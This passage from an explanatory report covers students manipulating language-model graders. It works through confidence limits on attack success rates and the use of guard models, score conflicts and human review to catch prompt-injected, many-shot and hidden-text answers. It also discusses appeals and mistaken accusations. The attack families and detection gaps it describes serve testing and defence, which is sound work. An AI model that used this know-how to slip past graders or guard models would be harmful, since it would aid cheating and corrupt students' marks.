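Suppose none of 300 attacked answers gains a full point. The formula for a guard model's false alarms also applies here. If the attack really worked on 1% of answers, the chance of seeing no successes in 300 independent trials would be

$$0.99^{300} \approx 0.049,$$

so a grader with a true rate of 1% would pass this test about one time in twenty. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%, but can't say that it is zero. For $n$ trials, a quick approximation for the upper limit is $3/n$.

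| Trials with no success | Highest true rate still plausible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 18 | 15% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

The first row describes Hajizada and colleagues' result for GPT-4.1, which resisted all 18 of their attacked answers. Even if the 18 trials were independent, one attack in seven could still work on this grader. They weren't independent, because the researchers applied six attacks to each of only three answers.

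Answers to the same question tend to succeed or fail together, which makes 300 trials less informative than they appear. If each of $k$ questions contributes $m$ answers, and results within a question have a correlation of $\rho$, the test is worth roughly

$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{km}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent trials. With 30 answers to each of 10 questions and a correlation of 0.1, that is about 77, and the upper limit rises from 1% to nearly 4%. One answer to each of 300 questions would be better, though few schools have that many. Grading one answer five times doesn't make it five trials either.

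The limit also applies only to the attacks tested, however many trials are run. If the 300 trials consist of 60 from each of five families of attack, the limit for any one family is 5%. The limit for each family matters because students will copy whichever one works. A tester who wants a 1% limit for each family needs 300 trials of each.

A school that tests several graders and keeps the first to pass can also end up with one that passed by luck. If attacks have a true success rate of 1% against each of ten graders, the chance that at least one grader gets through 300 trials without a successful attack is about 40%. The school should test its chosen grader again on new answers.

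Even a 1% attack success rate may be too high for repeated use. A student who adds an attack to 30 answers over a term would have a 26% chance of at least one success, if the attempts are independent. One wrong grade hardly matters in a quiz, but in a national exam, 1% of the attacked answers could be a lot of wrong grades.

### What human review would catch

Suppose a grader has marked 10,000 answers, of which 40 got full marks through manipulation and the other 9,960 are honest. Of the 40, twenty contain hand-written instructions, ten contain many-shot attacks, and ten are fluent answers with nothing true in them. The table compares ways of choosing which answers a teacher reads, assuming each takes 30 seconds.

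| Answers the teacher reads | Number | Time | Manipulated scores found, out of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 10,000 | 83 hours | Up to 40 |
| A random 5% | 500 | 4 hours | 2 |
| Those a guard model flags | 65 | Half an hour | 27 |
| High scores that conflict with other evidence | 330 | Just under 3 hours | 30 |
| Those in either of the last two groups | 370 | 3 hours | 37 |

The guard model's figures use PIGuard's detection rates and false alarm rate from the Michigan State study, and assume that the model misses all ten answers without instructions. The figures for conflicting scores are invented. They assume that three-quarters of the manipulated answers come from students who usually do badly, and that 300 honest answers also look too good for the students who wrote them. The last row assumes that the two methods miss answers independently.

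Reading every answer works only if the teacher decides on a mark before seeing the grader's. A tired teacher who sees "3 out of 3" next to a fluent paragraph may just agree. If teachers did that for a third of the manipulated answers, 13 of the 40 would keep the grader's mark. Marking first also protects against hidden text, because the teacher marks only what is visible on the page. But a school that does this for every answer saves little marking time, so the grader is worth using only if its feedback or second opinion is useful.

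A random sample contains few manipulated answers but has an 87% chance of containing at least one of the 40. If students have shared an attack, the school can then search every answer for the same string. Of the partial methods, only random sampling gives a fair estimate of the grader's accuracy, because the others select unusual answers.

Flags require the least reading time, but they have to come from a separate guard model, because the grader's own comments would reveal fewer than one of the 40 at the 1.4% rate that Wanjura and colleagues found for leading models.

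Comparing scores with other evidence is the only low-effort method here that doesn't depend on recognising a known attack. If a student gets full marks on condensation but fails every multiple-choice question about it, a teacher should read the answer. The evidence has to come from outside the grader, because a student who attacks every answer on a paper will have consistently high scores, and comparing the answers with one another won't expose the attack. The method also flags students who have suddenly improved, so the teacher should treat a conflict as a reason to read the answer, not to accuse the student.

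For a practice quiz, reviewing a small random sample of answers is probably enough. Where marks count and the rules allow partial review, a school could review flagged answers, answers with conflicting scores and a random sample. The school has to read all work that falls under JCQ's rule.

### Notice, appeals and mistaken accusations

Students need to know that a language model will read their answers and that giving it instructions in an answer counts as cheating. The Taiwanese course had no such rule, and nearly half of its students tried to manipulate the grader. City & Guilds, another awarding body, requires schools and colleges to explain clearly how they use AI in marking, and says that learners should know how to raise concerns. Hajizada and colleagues told their students that AI would help with grading, and instructors reviewed every score before releasing it.

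The rule should also make clear to students what they may still write. A student might normally write "Please ignore my first answer" to a teacher, but it is literally an instruction to the grader. A student answering a question about computer security might quote a prompt injection as an example. Invisible characters can also have innocent causes. Persian spelling and many emoji use some of them, and mixed Arabic and English text may contain characters that control its direction. Hajizada and colleagues' software sends work with suspicious characters to a person, which is sensible if that person knows about these causes.

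A mistaken accusation of cheating can harm a student more than a wrong score. Bauckham (2026) reports in *Letter to Exam Board CEOs from Sir Ian Bauckham* that in 1,125 cases in 2025, students lost an entire GCSE or A level for breaking exam rules. Those cases weren't about language-model graders, but they show how severe the penalties can be. A school should have a teacher mark the flagged answer on its merits before separately investigating any suspected cheating. The student should be able to see the flagged text and explain it. Students can copy hidden text from a web page without noticing, so finding it in an answer doesn't prove that the student meant to cheat.

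Appeals mostly correct scores that are too low, since few students will complain about a score that is too high. A school therefore can't take a lack of appeals as evidence that nobody has manipulated its grader. In the Estonian exam, which people mark, 51% of 69 appeals led to a higher score in 2023, as did 60% of 96 appeals in 2024, according to Karjus and colleagues. Only about 1% of students appealed each year, and they presumably had some reason to think their scores were wrong, so these figures don't show how accurate the other scores were.

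Bauckham, Ofqual's chief regulator, told MPs in January 2026 that students should be able to ask why they got a particular mark. He also said that the current appeals system would be "complex and difficult" to run if AI had been the primary marker (Sky News, *'Cause for anxiety' over AI being used by students to cheat*, 2026). To make an appeal workable, a school should keep the answer as the student submitted it, the text that reached the grader after any cleaning, every score from every run, and the versions of the model, prompt and rubric. With these records, a student could show, for example, that a filter had deleted the word "condenses" from their answer.

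When a student appeals a score, someone who hasn't seen the grader's score should mark the answer again. Running the same grader again would either repeat its mistake or, with a model as variable as GPT-5 was in Hajizada and colleagues' test, give the student a new score that depends partly on chance.
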